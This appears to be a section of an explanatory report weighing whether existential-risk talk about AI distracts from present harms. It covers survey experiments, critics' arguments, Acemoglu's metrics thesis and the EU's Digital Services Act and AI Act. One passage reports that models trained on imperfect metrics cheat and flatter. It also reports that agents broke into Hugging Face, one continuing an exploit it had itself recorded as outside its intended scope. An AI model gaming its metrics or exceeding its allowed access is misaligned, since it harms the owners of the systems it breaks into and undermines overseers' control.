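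Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they differed mainly in content.

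Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their estimated effects on ratings of immediate harms were:

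| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers adjusted the *P* values for the large number of hypotheses they tested, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant. A negative effect would indicate distraction. The only negative effect, on impact in the second study, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Regardless of which headlines they had read, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and considered the immediate harms more likely.

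This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation. It does not show what years of such coverage would do, or how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other.

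In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues divided the critics' case into four supposed institutional effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, more corporate talk of future risks, and more legislation about future systems. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

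They find little support for the case. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that rise more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite an earlier analysis, which found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it still received funding. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms while doing little about existential ones.

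One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check the evidence themselves. A more serious limitation is that steady or growing attention to present harms does not rule out distraction. Public interest in AI rose sharply after 2022, and attention to present harms might have grown even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

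Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, make the critics' case about resources. They point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused AI safety research, and to a fellowship it funded that placed someone in the office of a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. They also think existential risk is a convenient subject for companies because it does not threaten their current business. That claim looks weaker since the leaders of several AI companies joined calls in 2026 to slow frontier AI development, which would cost them money if they followed through.

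Loi and colleagues' deeper objection is to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If the future could contain a trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would count as saving a million lives, more than almost any reform of a feed could save today. They argue that anyone who calculates like this will always give present harms lower priority, so the two sides cannot cooperate as equals. They also think the probabilities are guesses that look like measurements, and that the method doesn't take rights into account.

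However, the same calculation can favour present-day work. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermists neglect a causal chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves society unable to coordinate against existential threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing AI may magnify other existential risks. If reforming feeds reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, a longtermist would have to value it as highly as any other work with that effect. But the effects of long causal chains like this one are harder to estimate than those of short ones.

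This would not satisfy Loi and colleagues, because it makes a teenager's suffering matter mainly through its effect on humanity's distant future. They want people to act on present harms because those harms are wrong in themselves. Someone can fully agree with them and still think that work on present harms belongs to another field.

### A common cause with different remedies

The economist Daron Acemoglu has suggested that bad metrics connect the two problems. In a 2026 article for Social Europe, he argued that AI companies train their models to maximize imperfect metrics, such as user approval, engagement and the share of tasks completed, and that this produces cheating and flattery. He sees the same pattern in the agents that broke into Hugging Face. One of them recorded that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing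 it. He thinks social media became harmful through the same preoccupation with fast growth and a few narrow metrics. AI is much more capable than feed algorithms, so repeating the mistake could do far more harm.

Acemoglu separates the question of whose interests AI serves, including those of workers and people in poorer countries, from the more urgent task of preventing a rogue superintelligence. He says the two need different kinds of response. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape human control. He compares today's models to a car with a powerful engine and faulty brakes.

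He proposes using simpler metrics that are harder to game and limiting each model to a clearly defined area, such as legal work. This might help with general-purpose agents, but a recommender system already has a narrow task. Facebook's formula was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and publishers still learned to exploit it. Improving a feed requires a better measure of what its users value and a company willing to accept lower engagement. Containing an agent that breaks into other people's computers also requires secure test environments and close monitoring, which would not help someone who can't stop scrolling.

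Human failings might seem to be another common cause, and Facebook's delays in correcting its ranking seem to be an example. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if people are careless, selfish or short-sighted. On this view, society has little need for separate work on superintelligence because it already has good reason to address those failings. They reply that people can do both kinds of work, and that they may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Humanity might also get only one chance to respond to a superintelligence.

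### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union regulates both problems without treating them as one field. Its Digital Services Act covers recommender systems as part of the platforms that use them. Online platforms must explain the main factors that determine their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must assess risks such as harm to elections, children, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The European Commission investigated TikTok's addictive design under this law.

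The AI Act deals with the most capable AI mainly through its rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's introductory recitals list problems of human control and alignment among the risks to consider. An ordinary ranking model falls outside these rules because it performs only one kind of task. It may still count as an AI system, since the Act's definition mentions recommendations, so the ban on certain harmful manipulative techniques could apply to it.

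The Digital Services Act and the AI Act overlap when a very large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. Under the AI Act's recitals, if the platform has met its duties under the Digital Services Act, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A feed that used such a model to write posts for each user could therefore need experts who study its effects on readers and experts who test what the model might do.
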